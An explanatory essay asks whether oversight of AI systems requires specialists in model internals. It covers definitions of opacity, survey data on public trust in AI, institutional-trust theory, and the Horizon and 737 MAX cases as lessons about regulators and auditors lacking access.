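# Whether oversight of AI systems requires specialists who understand their internals

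## What makes a system opaque, and to whom?

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its engineers designed the procedure that trained it, but they cannot fully explain how it arrives at a given answer. Most machines that people use without understanding them are different, because somebody else does understand them. Few riders of a lift could describe its brakes or its control circuit, but this does little harm because engineers designed it, each part has a known job, and a technician can usually trace the fault when it stops between floors.

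Nobody fully understands how a language model works. This matters for oversight, which means people checking what an AI system does, with the power to correct, restrict or stop it. Overseers might need specialists who study the system's internals, meaning the numbers inside it and the computations performed with them. Or testing, a good track record and institutions that catch mistakes might give overseers enough confidence. People disagree about which, partly because they use the word "opaque" for several different conditions.

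### Weights, activations and training

A language model is a neural network, a very large arithmetical formula made up of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum. For example, if a neuron receives the numbers 2 and 3, its weights are 0.5 and −1, and its rule turns any negative sum into zero, then the sum is −2 and the neuron puts out 0. If the second weight were 0.2, the same inputs would give 1.6. The weights stay the same between conversations until the developer trains the model again. The activations are the values the neurons produce for a particular input, so they change with every word. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes them as long lists of numbers that stand between the words going in and the words coming out.

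Large models have billions of weights, often hundreds of billions, and nobody chooses them by hand. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure for a network that learns from labelled examples. Researchers fix the architecture, which is the number of neurons and how they connect. They give the weights starting values and choose a loss function, a formula that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. An algorithm then changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss. Finally, the researchers test the network on examples they held back from training. The first stage of training a language model is much the same, with the next piece of a text as the right answer. Later stages adjust the weights towards replies that score well.

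Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, whether or not a person can understand the result, and it produces no design drawings or labelled parts. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, contrasted this with ordinary software, in which a video-game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. Generative AI systems, he said, are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his colleague Chris Olah.

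Stein and Raidl doubt that a full record of the training would fill the gap. They separate prediction opacity, which is ignorance of the patterns a finished network encodes, from learning opacity, which is ignorance of how the weights developed as they did. Learning opacity can remain even when designers watch every step of training. Small differences in the starting weights may lead to very different results, the optimisation feeds back on itself, and the outcome depends sensitively on the training data. Since these features are basic to how networks learn, Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. I would read "irreducible" narrowly if they did not leave open what counts as understanding.

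Forecasters can't predict the weather months ahead because it is too sensitive to starting conditions, but they have still learned a great deal about climate. The same may hold for networks.

### Where opacity comes from

Difficulty of this kind is only one reason a system may be opaque. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises a widely used 2016 account by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, which gives three causes of opacity: a company or state deliberately keeps the system secret; the people looking at it lack the technical skill to read code; or machine learning handles information at a scale and in a form that do not match human reasoning.

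Disclosure removes secrecy, and a court that cannot read code can call an expert who can. Neither remedy does much when a system is opaque because the way it works doesn't match human reasoning. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes, calls this "natural opacity" and treats it as a new problem for the law, because it is inherent in the technology and hiring experts does not remove it.

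People can easily mistake secrecy for inherent opacity. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that companies and agencies often hide their systems by choice. The usual excuses are trade secrets and the fear that applicants will game the rules, and both can cover up bias or poor work. Cofone and Strandburg also think that people overstate technical opacity. Even where nobody can explain the computation, the owner can publish how often the system errs, in which direction, and for which groups. That seems right, though error rates describe only the cases that somebody has counted.

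Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that even a person with the skill to understand a model in principle may fail in practice, because it has too many connections to go through or because a new version replaces it before the review is done. They also call virtually all systems that learn from large datasets opaque in principle. Their case for this is weaker, because one of their grounds is that the underlying mathematics may not yet be known, and research could change that.

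### Opaque to a person, at a time

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the definition that most later work starts from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about the process that bears on whether to believe its result. It is *essentially* opaque to that person if human nature makes that knowledge impossible. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which do so many calculations so quickly that no person or group could follow them all.

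On this definition, a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. A lift is opaque to its rider but not to its engineer, and a rider who retrains as an engineer will come to understand it. Research can make a system less opaque, and a system can become more opaque if the people who understood it retire and nobody replaces them.

Humphreys's account of opacity is weakest on what a person would have to know. Beisbart (2021) poses a dilemma for it in *Opacity thought through*. If we divide a simulation into a few large stages, scientists may well know what each one produces, in which case the simulation is not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that anyone needs to.

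The dilemma is worse for language models. Anyone who holds the weights can have a computer print out every multiplication behind an answer, and each one is trivial to check, but the printout doesn't describe the computation at a level that means something to a person. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point, that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and we still wouldn't know where in it to find turbulence or temperature. Beisbart's own proposal handles this difficulty better. It defines a method as opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise, so partial progress in reading a model makes it less opaque.

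Having access to a system is also different from understanding it. Black-box access lets a person only give a system inputs and see its outputs, including any reasoning the model writes out. White-box access adds the weights and activations. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude keep the weights of their leading models private, while other developers publish theirs, which gives anyone with enough hardware white-box access. Publishing the weights doesn't make them any easier to interpret.

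### Blackboxing and social opacity

A system can also become opaque because people stop trying to understand it. The French sociologist Bruno Latour used the word "blackboxing" for how scientific and technical work becomes invisible through its own success. While a machine runs well, people attend to its inputs and outputs and forget the complexity between them. Latour found it paradoxical that the most successful technologies become the most obscure. Blackboxing can happen without secrecy or difficult mathematics, as it does with lifts.

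When a lift falls or an aircraft crashes, investigators can usually take it apart to find the cause, and others learn from what they find. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) worries that language models make this harder, because investigators may establish that a model's output contributed to a disaster and still be unsure which instructions or internal states produced it. In the comments below the essay, one reader asked whether the same complaint applies to cars and refrigerators, which hardly anyone understands. Another answered that the test is whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the causes of a failure, and for a refrigerator they generally can. This is a good test, and it explains why it is harmless for riders not to understand how a lift works. However, Schliesser describes no actual failed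 investigation, so it remains to be shown how much language models hinder such work.

Blackboxing can lead to a condition naturally called "social opacity", though the phrase has no settled definition. HLRS's *Looking Inside Simulation's Black Box*, an account of a 2018 workshop at the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, traces some opacity to the social make-up of large projects, where each scientist relies on parts that others built. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) attributes the social side of opacity to citizens who cannot follow a technical explanation and so interpret it in their own way. A broader definition is more useful for oversight: a system is socially opaque when those who depend on it have stopped asking, or cannot ask, how it works and whether it is sound, regardless of what specialists could find out. A system is technically opaque when nobody, including its makers,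 can fully explain how it reaches its outputs.

The two vary independently, as four examples show.

| | People still examine it | People have stopped asking, or cannot ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Its makers can explain it** | Openly published encryption: most users do not understand it, but outside experts can study it and look for flaws | A bank's scoring system: the bank could find out why it refused a customer, but tells the customer only that "the system has decided" |
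| **Nobody can explain it in full** | A climate simulation: nobody can check all its calculations by hand, but scientists publish its details and study its results | A language model in an office routine: it has replaced steps that staff could once follow, and nobody reviews what it does |

The encryption example draws on *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which observes that open practices in security benefit everyone, including the many who could never evaluate them. The bank example comes from Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), which uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases where the institution could explain but does not. Beisbart discusses the climate simulation. Schliesser expects offices to redesign their work around language models, displacing steps that people could survey.

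The table classifies uses of a technology more than technologies themselves. The same language model could belong in either of the lower cells, depending on whether anyone monitors it. The lift belongs at the top left only because inspectors ask questions on behalf of its riders, who stopped asking long ago. If the inspections lapsed, the lift would move to the right even if its machinery stayed the same.

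### What there is to understand, and who needs to

"Understanding a system" can mean knowing how it behaves and where it fails, how its developers trained it, or the mechanism by which it computes its outputs. A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Cofone and Strandburg recall a program that Amazon developed to screen job applicants' CVs. Testing showed that it disadvantaged women, which is knowledge of behaviour. Recognising that the program had reproduced the industry's existing bias takes some knowledge of its training and data. Amazon could abandon the program without knowing which weights caused the bias. If the company had wanted to keep it, the mechanism might have mattered more, because a repaired program can pass the old tests and still disadvantage women in ways nobody thought to test.

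An overseer who knows how a system was trained learns less from this about a language model than about a program like Amazon's. Another commenter on Schliesser's essay, who works in operations research, explained why. Developers train an ordinary predictive model to answer one question, with a known measure of success. A language model is first trained to predict text and then tuned towards measures that outsiders cannot see, and users give it tasks of every sort. Even an overseer who knew every detail of the training would not know how well the model does any one of those tasks.

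Four parties may need some of this understanding, each for a different purpose. Members of the public, who live with a system's decisions, mostly need to know whether someone competent has examined it and how to contest a result. Front-line overseers, such as doctors, caseworkers and programmers, review individual outputs or actions at work and need to know when to distrust them. Wood and Rebera imagine a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. An officer looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing further. The officer has caught the error without knowing what caused it, but only because the video provides a way to check that doesn't depend on the system.

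Auditors examine a whole system, before or during its use, and report on whether it is sound. They look for patterns that no single case reveals, and what they can learn depends on their access. Black-box access may be enough to study the system's behaviour, but auditors need the developer's records to study its training, and its weights and activations to study its internal mechanism. Regulators are the public authorities that set the rules and can demand evidence or forbid a use. They must judge whether the evidence supports a decision, though they might never examine the model themselves.

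Specialists, meaning people trained to examine a model's internals or how it was made, may work for a developer, an auditor or a regulator, so they are not a fifth party. The claim that oversight needs them could mean that some auditor or regulator should have such people to call on, which is a serious proposal, or that every caseworker should be able to interpret a model's activations, which is not feasible.

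## Is public trust in AI growing, and does it stop people asking how AI works?

Lift riders can safely stop asking about the brakes because inspectors keep checking them. A common worry about AI is that people will trust it so much that nobody insists on inspections. This worry assumes that public trust in AI is growing, and that trust makes people stop asking how a system works and whether it is sound. Surveys give good reason to doubt the first claim. The second is harder to test, and people can also lose the habit or the means of asking without trusting AI at all.

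These questions are hard to answer partly because pollsters measure several different things. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one expects it to work well, for example by acting on its recommendations or giving it personal data. Reliance means depending on a system, whatever one thinks of it. A clerk who dislikes the office chatbot but needs it to meet a deadline relies on it without much trust. Checking is also distinct from trust, since some people verify the output of tools they trust and others don't verify the output of tools they distrust.

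### Trust has fallen while use has risen

Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, partly funded by the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They could compare answers from 2022 and 2024 in 17 of those countries.

The Pew Research Center has asked US adults since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the results by year. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), also from Pew, reports a survey of 5,119 adults about their use of chatbots and their confidence in companies and government. Rainie and Anderson (2026) at Elon University have also tracked AI use, in *Human Purpose in Peril*, as has AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC.

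| What people said | Where | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 17 countries | 52% (2022) | 43% (2024) | Gillespie and colleagues |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 17 countries | 63% (2022) | 56% (2024) | Gillespie and colleagues |
| Worried about AI systems | 17 countries | 49% (2022) | 62% (2024) | Gillespie and colleagues |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | US | 37% (2021) | 52% (2026) | Park |
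| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | US | 59% (2024) | 59% (2026) | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | US | 62% (2024) | 67% (2026) | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Use AI chatbots | US | 33% (2024) | 49% (2026) | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Used a large language model in the past week | US | 52% (early 2025) | 65% (May 2026) | Rainie and Anderson |
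| Use AI chatbots daily | US | 6% (2024) | 11% (2026) | AP-NORC |

Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries. It dropped from 43% to 21% in Japan and from 67% to 53% in Brazil, so the decline is not limited to English-speaking or rich countries. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people who used AI more became more aware of its limits. This is plausible, but comparing two dates can't establish it.

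Concern about AI among Americans jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and has barely changed since. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably in early October, up from 42% a month before. This suggests opinion may be improving, but one month's change is weak evidence, and people can view AI favourably without trusting it.

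Surveys give different figures for how many Americans use AI. More Americans told Rainie and Anderson that they had used a language model in the past week than told Pew that they use chatbots at all, so the surveys must be counting different things or different people. The rise in use is more believable, because three teams found it separately. Pew changed its question between 2024 and 2026, but that probably doesn't explain the increase. The old wording asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, which includes people who tried one once and gave up, so the new wording is if anything narrower.

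Other polls show that many Americans distrust AI companies and their leaders. In a CNN poll that Good Morning America reported in June 2026, 69% said they trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users. In August, about three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Anthropic's Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and roughly 70% did not trust OpenAI's Sam Altman to do so, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). The article also describes anger about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. These votes are weak evidence about trust in AI systems, because someone could oppose data centres and still trust what a chatbot writes. Capital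 B reported that opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

People's expectations of AI are also a poor measure of how much they trust it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of Anthropic's staff. Someone may trust AI less because they expect it to become that capable.

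### Depending on AI without trusting it

Many people don't check AI carefully, even if trust in it is low. Two in three employees surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. These figures are shares of people who admit to the behaviour, so they don't measure how much AI output goes unchecked. Only half of students said they regularly engage critically with AI tools and their output.

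Many people worry about depending too much on AI. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 39% of users said they were becoming overly dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 56% feared such dependency, the second most common fear after job losses. People can be uneasy about relying on AI and still do it, presumably because it saves time. Gillespie and colleagues offer another reason. People had more faith in AI's technical ability to provide a useful service (65%) than in its safety, security and ethical soundness (52%), and they experience its usefulness every day.

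Reliance without trust can therefore produce social opacity in at least two ways. Some people don't know there is anything to ask about. Nearly half of the respondents in the 47 countries were unaware that social media uses AI, although 90% used social media. Others don't know that the work they depend on was made with AI. Over half of employees said they avoid revealing when they use AI and present its output as their own. A manager or client who receives a report under an employee's name has no reason to ask how a language model arrived at it. A campaign to make the public more sceptical of AI would do little for either group, because neither needs to trust AI to rely on it.

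### Knowles and Richards on institutional trust

In *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), Bran Knowles of Lancaster University and John Richards of IBM argue that the public is "subject to" AI more than it uses it, because banks, employers and agencies use AI to make decisions about people. They argue that this changes what public trust can be.

They criticize a model of trust that researchers developed for colleagues at work. In that model, a person judges whether a colleague is able, well-meaning and principled, chooses whether to take a risk on her, acts on that choice, and watches what happens in order to adjust. An ordinary person dealing with AI has trouble at every stage. She can't assess the systems, because that takes expertise, there are too many of them, and she often doesn't know she is dealing with one. She can't weigh risks she doesn't understand. She usually has no choice to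 make either, since she can't opt out of a bank's credit model the way she can decline a gadget in a shop. Her distrust therefore puts no pressure on the makers, because she has no purchase to withhold.

Knowles and Richards conclude that people can only trust or distrust AI as a whole, which they call "AI-as-an-institution". By this they mean the wider system of rules that companies must follow and resources for enforcing them, not the companies themselves.

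The idea comes from the sociologist Anthony Giddens. Modern societies are too complicated for people to know personally everyone they depend on, so people trust systems, such as medicine or the courts, on the assumption that the system has its own ways of keeping its members honest. Giddens describes the structure of such systems under three headings, and Knowles and Richards apply all of them to AI:

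- **Signification** is the set of signs by which people recognise what they are dealing with. A white coat in a hospital signifies a doctor. AI has no equivalent, because there is no agreed sign of a trustworthy system.
- **Legitimation** is the set of norms, which visible punishments keep alive. Companies and governments have published many statements of principle about AI, but these rarely prescribe how to put the principles into practice, and a norm loses its force if nobody suffers for breaking it.
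- **Domination** is power over things and people. For AI it would mean regulators with the technical skill and legal authority to forbid a system.

People learn about such systems at what Giddens calls access points, where they meet a representative. A patient can't evaluate medical science, but she can see whether her doctor follows the rules and whether anyone would stop him if he didn't. Sociologists call conduct that builds trust in this way "facework". For AI, good facework would include announcing that auditors had found a harmful system and its owner had withdrawn it, while bad facework would include letting companies certify themselves.

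Knowles and Richards class public explanations of how an AI system works as bad facework, because they imply that each person ought to understand and judge the system herself, when the institution should do that for her. She needs to know that someone with the right skills has the resources to examine AI and the authority to enforce a verdict. The examiner would work from standard documents that developers have to keep and from a growing body of past rulings, similar to case law. Richards had already worked on one format for such documents, which may explain why the proposal relies so heavily on documentation.

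The argument still requires someone to understand AI systems, but it moves that duty from the public to auditors. Knowles and Richards, writing before ChatGPT, say that a system should have no part in a decision if nobody can explain to the relevant experts how it reaches that decision. Taken literally, their rule would bar every large language model from decisions about people. Anyone who accepts the argument but wants to allow language models in these decisions has to say what lesser kind of explanation would satisfy an auditor.

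### Do people's answers fit the model?

Gillespie and colleagues used structural equation modelling, which estimates how strongly each of several factors predicts an outcome when they are considered together. Confidence in institutions and existing safeguards was the strongest predictor of trust in AI, with a weight of 0.62, followed by expected benefits (0.23), knowledge of AI (0.11) and concern about risks (−0.08). The six countries with the most trust in AI (Nigeria, India, Egypt, China, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia) are also the six where a clear majority thinks current safeguards are sufficient.

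The 0.62 correlation probably makes the theory look stronger than it is. Part of the institutional measure is confidence in companies, governments and others to develop and use AI in the public interest, which is already close to trusting AI. Respondents also answered all the questions in the same survey, so a generally trusting person would score high on both measures. The correlation also doesn't show whether faith in safeguards produces trust in AI or the reverse, although Gillespie and colleagues speak of "drivers" of trust.

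The same survey gives reason to doubt that institutional trust will track the quality of oversight. In it, 83% of people were not aware of any law or policy on AI in their country, yet 43% agreed that current laws and safeguards were sufficient. Even if all of the 17% who knew of a law or policy were among those who agreed, at least a quarter of all respondents considered the safeguards sufficient without knowing of any law or policy.

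Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. Over the same two years, AP-NORC found a similar reversal between the parties in trust in information from federal agencies on any subject. The change of president is a much more likely cause than anything regulators learned about AI.

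People say they want checks on AI. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that US adults accept AI for various medical and administrative tasks but largely don't want it to work without human oversight. They seem to have in mind a doctor looking over the result. In the survey of 47 countries, 84% said they would be more willing to trust a system if a human could correct or override it, and the same share said they would if someone monitored its accuracy. Assurance by an independent third party, the option closest to Knowles and Richards's auditor, came last of the eight, though 74% still chose it.

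### Could visible checking lull the public?

Knowles and Richards want people to be able to live "both unconcerned and unharmed" by AI. But if people become unconcerned before they are protected from harm, they won't press legislators to pay for auditors, and they may not notice when the auditors' budget shrinks or their findings stop appearing. A certificate on a website costs much less than a real examination, and the two look alike to someone who can't assess the system. On this view, visible expert checking could create the social opacity that it was supposed to make harmless.

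Computer security has had the same problem. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* cites a warning by the security expert Bruce Schneier that publishing a program's code improves its security only if people actually study the code and the developers promptly fix any faults found. Users who hear that a program's code is public may feel equally safe whether or not any expert has read it.

Knowles and Richards acknowledge some of this. They warn that companies may use documentation to whitewash their systems, and they count on lawsuits from the public to keep the norms developing. But people are unlikely to sue unless they suspect that something has gone wrong, and Knowles and Richards also observe that discrimination by AI is hard to detect, which makes its victims less likely to go to court. If auditors failed, the public would have trouble detecting the failure, and even more trouble if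 it had been reassured about AI.

One weakness of the objection is that public concern creates demand for inspectors but doesn't by itself supply them or produce good oversight. Americans have been uneasy about AI for years, and 64% thought it was developing too fast in the AP-NORC poll covered by Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) describes voters who want lawmakers to rein AI in but trust neither party to do it.

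The danger of trusting a system is greatest when the people whose job is to question it stop doing so, as British courts did when they accepted figures from the Post Office's Horizon accounting software. Trust among the general public does more harm the more inspections depend on public pressure to continue. An auditor with secure funding and a duty to publish which systems fail its inspections, as well as which pass, could keep working even if the public largely lost interest. Publishing the failures would also give people an occasional reason to pay attention.

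### What would show that trust stops people asking

In the survey of 47 countries, people in more trusting countries tend to be more interested in learning about AI, so trust doesn't appear to make people less curious about how it works. In Nigeria, 79% are willing to trust AI and 97% want to learn more about it. In Finland, only about a quarter are willing to trust it, and two in five have little or no interest in learning more. Japan also combines low trust with low interest. Individuals who know more about AI and feel able to use it also tend to be keener to learn more, with a correlation of 0.48.

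This is weak evidence against a simple version of the lulling theory. People who want to learn about AI may want to use it to get a better job, rather than to find out whether a welfare agency's model is fair. Countries also differ in wealth, age and how readily people agree with a pollster.

Researchers would get better evidence by recording what people do. They could tell a random half of a large group that independent experts had approved a system, say nothing to the rest, and then give everyone a chance to look up its error rates or contest a decision. They would need to include some faulty systems. If people asked fewer questions about sound systems that experts had examined, they would only be saving time, and the institution would be working as Knowles and Richards intend. If the approval also made people miss faults they would otherwise have caught, that would suggest it had lulled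 them. Over a longer period, researchers could study places that introduced audits at different times, comparing auditors' budgets and the number of complaints, court challenges and journalists' requests for records before and after.

Surveys of attitudes can't show whether trust in AI causes people to stop asking how it works, even when pollsters repeat them every year. Experiments on whether individuals check a machine's work less as they come to rely on it provide better evidence of cause and effect, but most study one reviewer doing one task. Their findings may not apply to the public, whose demand for audits could fall even if each reviewer stayed alert, or persist while reviewers grew careless.

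## What happened when institutions relied on systems that outsiders had not examined?

Long before language models, institutions relied on computer systems that no outsider had properly examined. Some of the failures led to lawsuits, inquiries and studies that show how the faults came to light. The British Post Office prosecuted its own branch managers based on evidence from accounting software. The US aviation regulator approved an airliner without fully understanding its flight-control software, and hundreds of American hospitals installed a program that was poor at predicting sepsis. In each case the results gave an early sign of trouble, but the cases differ in whether anyone could interpret those results without knowing how the system worked.

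### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run most of Britain's post offices. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system that Fujitsu ran for the Post Office. If Horizon recorded more cash than a branch held, the Post Office generally told the subpostmaster to pay the difference. Between 2000 and 2014 it also prosecuted about one subpostmaster a week itself, for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people, including those prosecuted by other authorities. Some went to prison, many lost their savings, and some killed themselves. Cases are still under review. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) covers roughly 100 benefit-fraud prosecutions that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) brought with the Post Office's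 support.

The law of evidence made these convictions easier. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule because it seemed impractical as computers spread, and the courts fell back on an older presumption that a machine was working unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't. That presumption is sensible for a speedometer, which anyone can check against another device, but a subpostmaster who doubted Horizon could see only her own screen and receipts. The evidence that might have rebutted the presumption was in Fujitsu's error records, which she usually didn't know existed.

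Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors in Horizon and a ticket for each fault they investigated. In 2010 they were dealing with a bug called the "receipts and payments mismatch", which affected about 60 branches. It could make a discrepancy disappear from the subpostmaster's screen but not from the central records, so she believed her books balanced. According to notes of a meeting about the bug, Fujitsu and Post Office staff worried that publicity could affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had supplied evidence for its prosecutions had failed to mention bugs he knew about.

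Outsiders learned this slowly. The Post Office hired a firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, in 2012. A year later the firm reported that bugs had affected 76 branches, but the Post Office ended the firm's work in 2015. The decisive examination came after 555 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. In the 2019 trial of the "Horizon Issues", each side called an IT expert. The subpostmasters' expert read Fujitsu's error log and tickets, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. The Post Office's expert relied more on statistics. He estimated how often bugs could have affected an average branch and concluded they were much too rare to explain the losses.

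Mr Justice Fraser thought the assumptions behind those statistics unsound. The two experts did agree that there was strong evidence of at least a dozen separate bugs that had left lasting errors in branch accounts. An appendix to the judgment, the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), sets out the faults and the years in which branches experienced them, beginning with the receipts and payments mismatch. Fraser held that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, draw a lesson for litigants, who need a realistic case and careful expert and factual evidence. (Green led the subpostmasters' legal team.)

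Oversight was limited more by a lack of access than by a lack of expertise. The experts had to understand software, but they worked mainly from records of faults that Fujitsu had already diagnosed. Any competent specialist with the same documents could have done this years earlier.

Data on outcomes alone would probably not have shown whether the shortfalls at Post Office branches were real, because the Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, was usually the only measure of how much money a branch should have held. A long run of apparent thefts by people with clean records should have worried the Post Office, but it took the shortfalls as proof of dishonesty.

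Reform of the presumption has been slow. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on how criminal courts should treat software-generated evidence, and suggested leaving simple items such as text messages and breathalyser readings outside any new rule. It isn't clear that the law has changed since. The public inquiry into the scandal is separate, and the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to a dashboard of the inquiry's recommendations, with updates as recent as October.

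In 2020, lawyers and computer scientists sent the ministry a proposal that would require anyone relying on a computer's records to first disclose the computer's known errors. Judges wouldn't have to understand code. The proposal would probably have helped the subpostmasters more than the rule that Parliament repealed, which could be satisfied by a certificate that the computer was working.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

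Airlines, pilots and passengers trusted the Boeing 737 MAX because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certified it in March 2017. They relied on the FAA to examine the aircraft for them, and it had the duty, the legal power and some of the expertise to do so. Knowles and Richards want much the same arrangement for AI, so its failure with the 737 MAX is relevant to their proposal.

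The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier versions. When a sensor on the fuselage showed the nose pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS acted on only one reading.

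Boeing first designed the MCAS software for tight turns at high speed, which airliners rarely make. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds because the aircraft also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit on each movement from about 0.6 degrees to about 2.5. After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The team's chair describes a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system" in its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

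The safety analysis relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. This figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to notice a malfunction and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot could supposedly overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second assumption, and Boeing had evidence against it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, recounts that in 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". In ten seconds, the later version of MCAS could move the stabiliser through its full 2.5 degrees.

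On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem with the stabiliser and told the crew to switch off its electrical power, and they landed safely. The captain's report didn't mention that they had switched off the power. The next day, with a different crew, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before it crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then issued instructions for handling the problem, but in March 2019 another faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 people.

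#### What the regulator knew

Like most aviation authorities, the FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in this scheme. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to cover five families of airliner. The FAA initially let Boeing accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and later delegated more. It at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too.

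The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and so couldn't independently assess Boeing's work on it. Some officials had heard of the software, but Boeing had spread its description across many documents that went to disconnected groups. Boeing didn't update the certification plans when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received the hazard analysis as a summary, too late to influence the design.

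Some of this was deliberate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found minutes from 2013 in which Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a "new function" might bring more certification work and pilot training. In March 2016, hours after managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee, whose Democratic staff wrote the report, couldn't tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

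A well-informed reviewer might still have missed the danger by following the rules. Because the MAX was a new version of an old aircraft, the FAA concentrated on what Boeing had changed and on the parts those changes affected. The danger came from how an old sensor could affect MCAS, the new software. Boeing hadn't changed the sensors and MCAS didn't affect them, so they fell outside the FAA's focus.

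More specialists at the FAA might have prevented the crashes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA involvement would likely have led to a safer design. If the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a formal analysis of this new use of the stabiliser, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the pilot's other control over the nose. The team was judging with hindsight, but a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, so a competent person could see the problem in advance. The concern never reached the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure".

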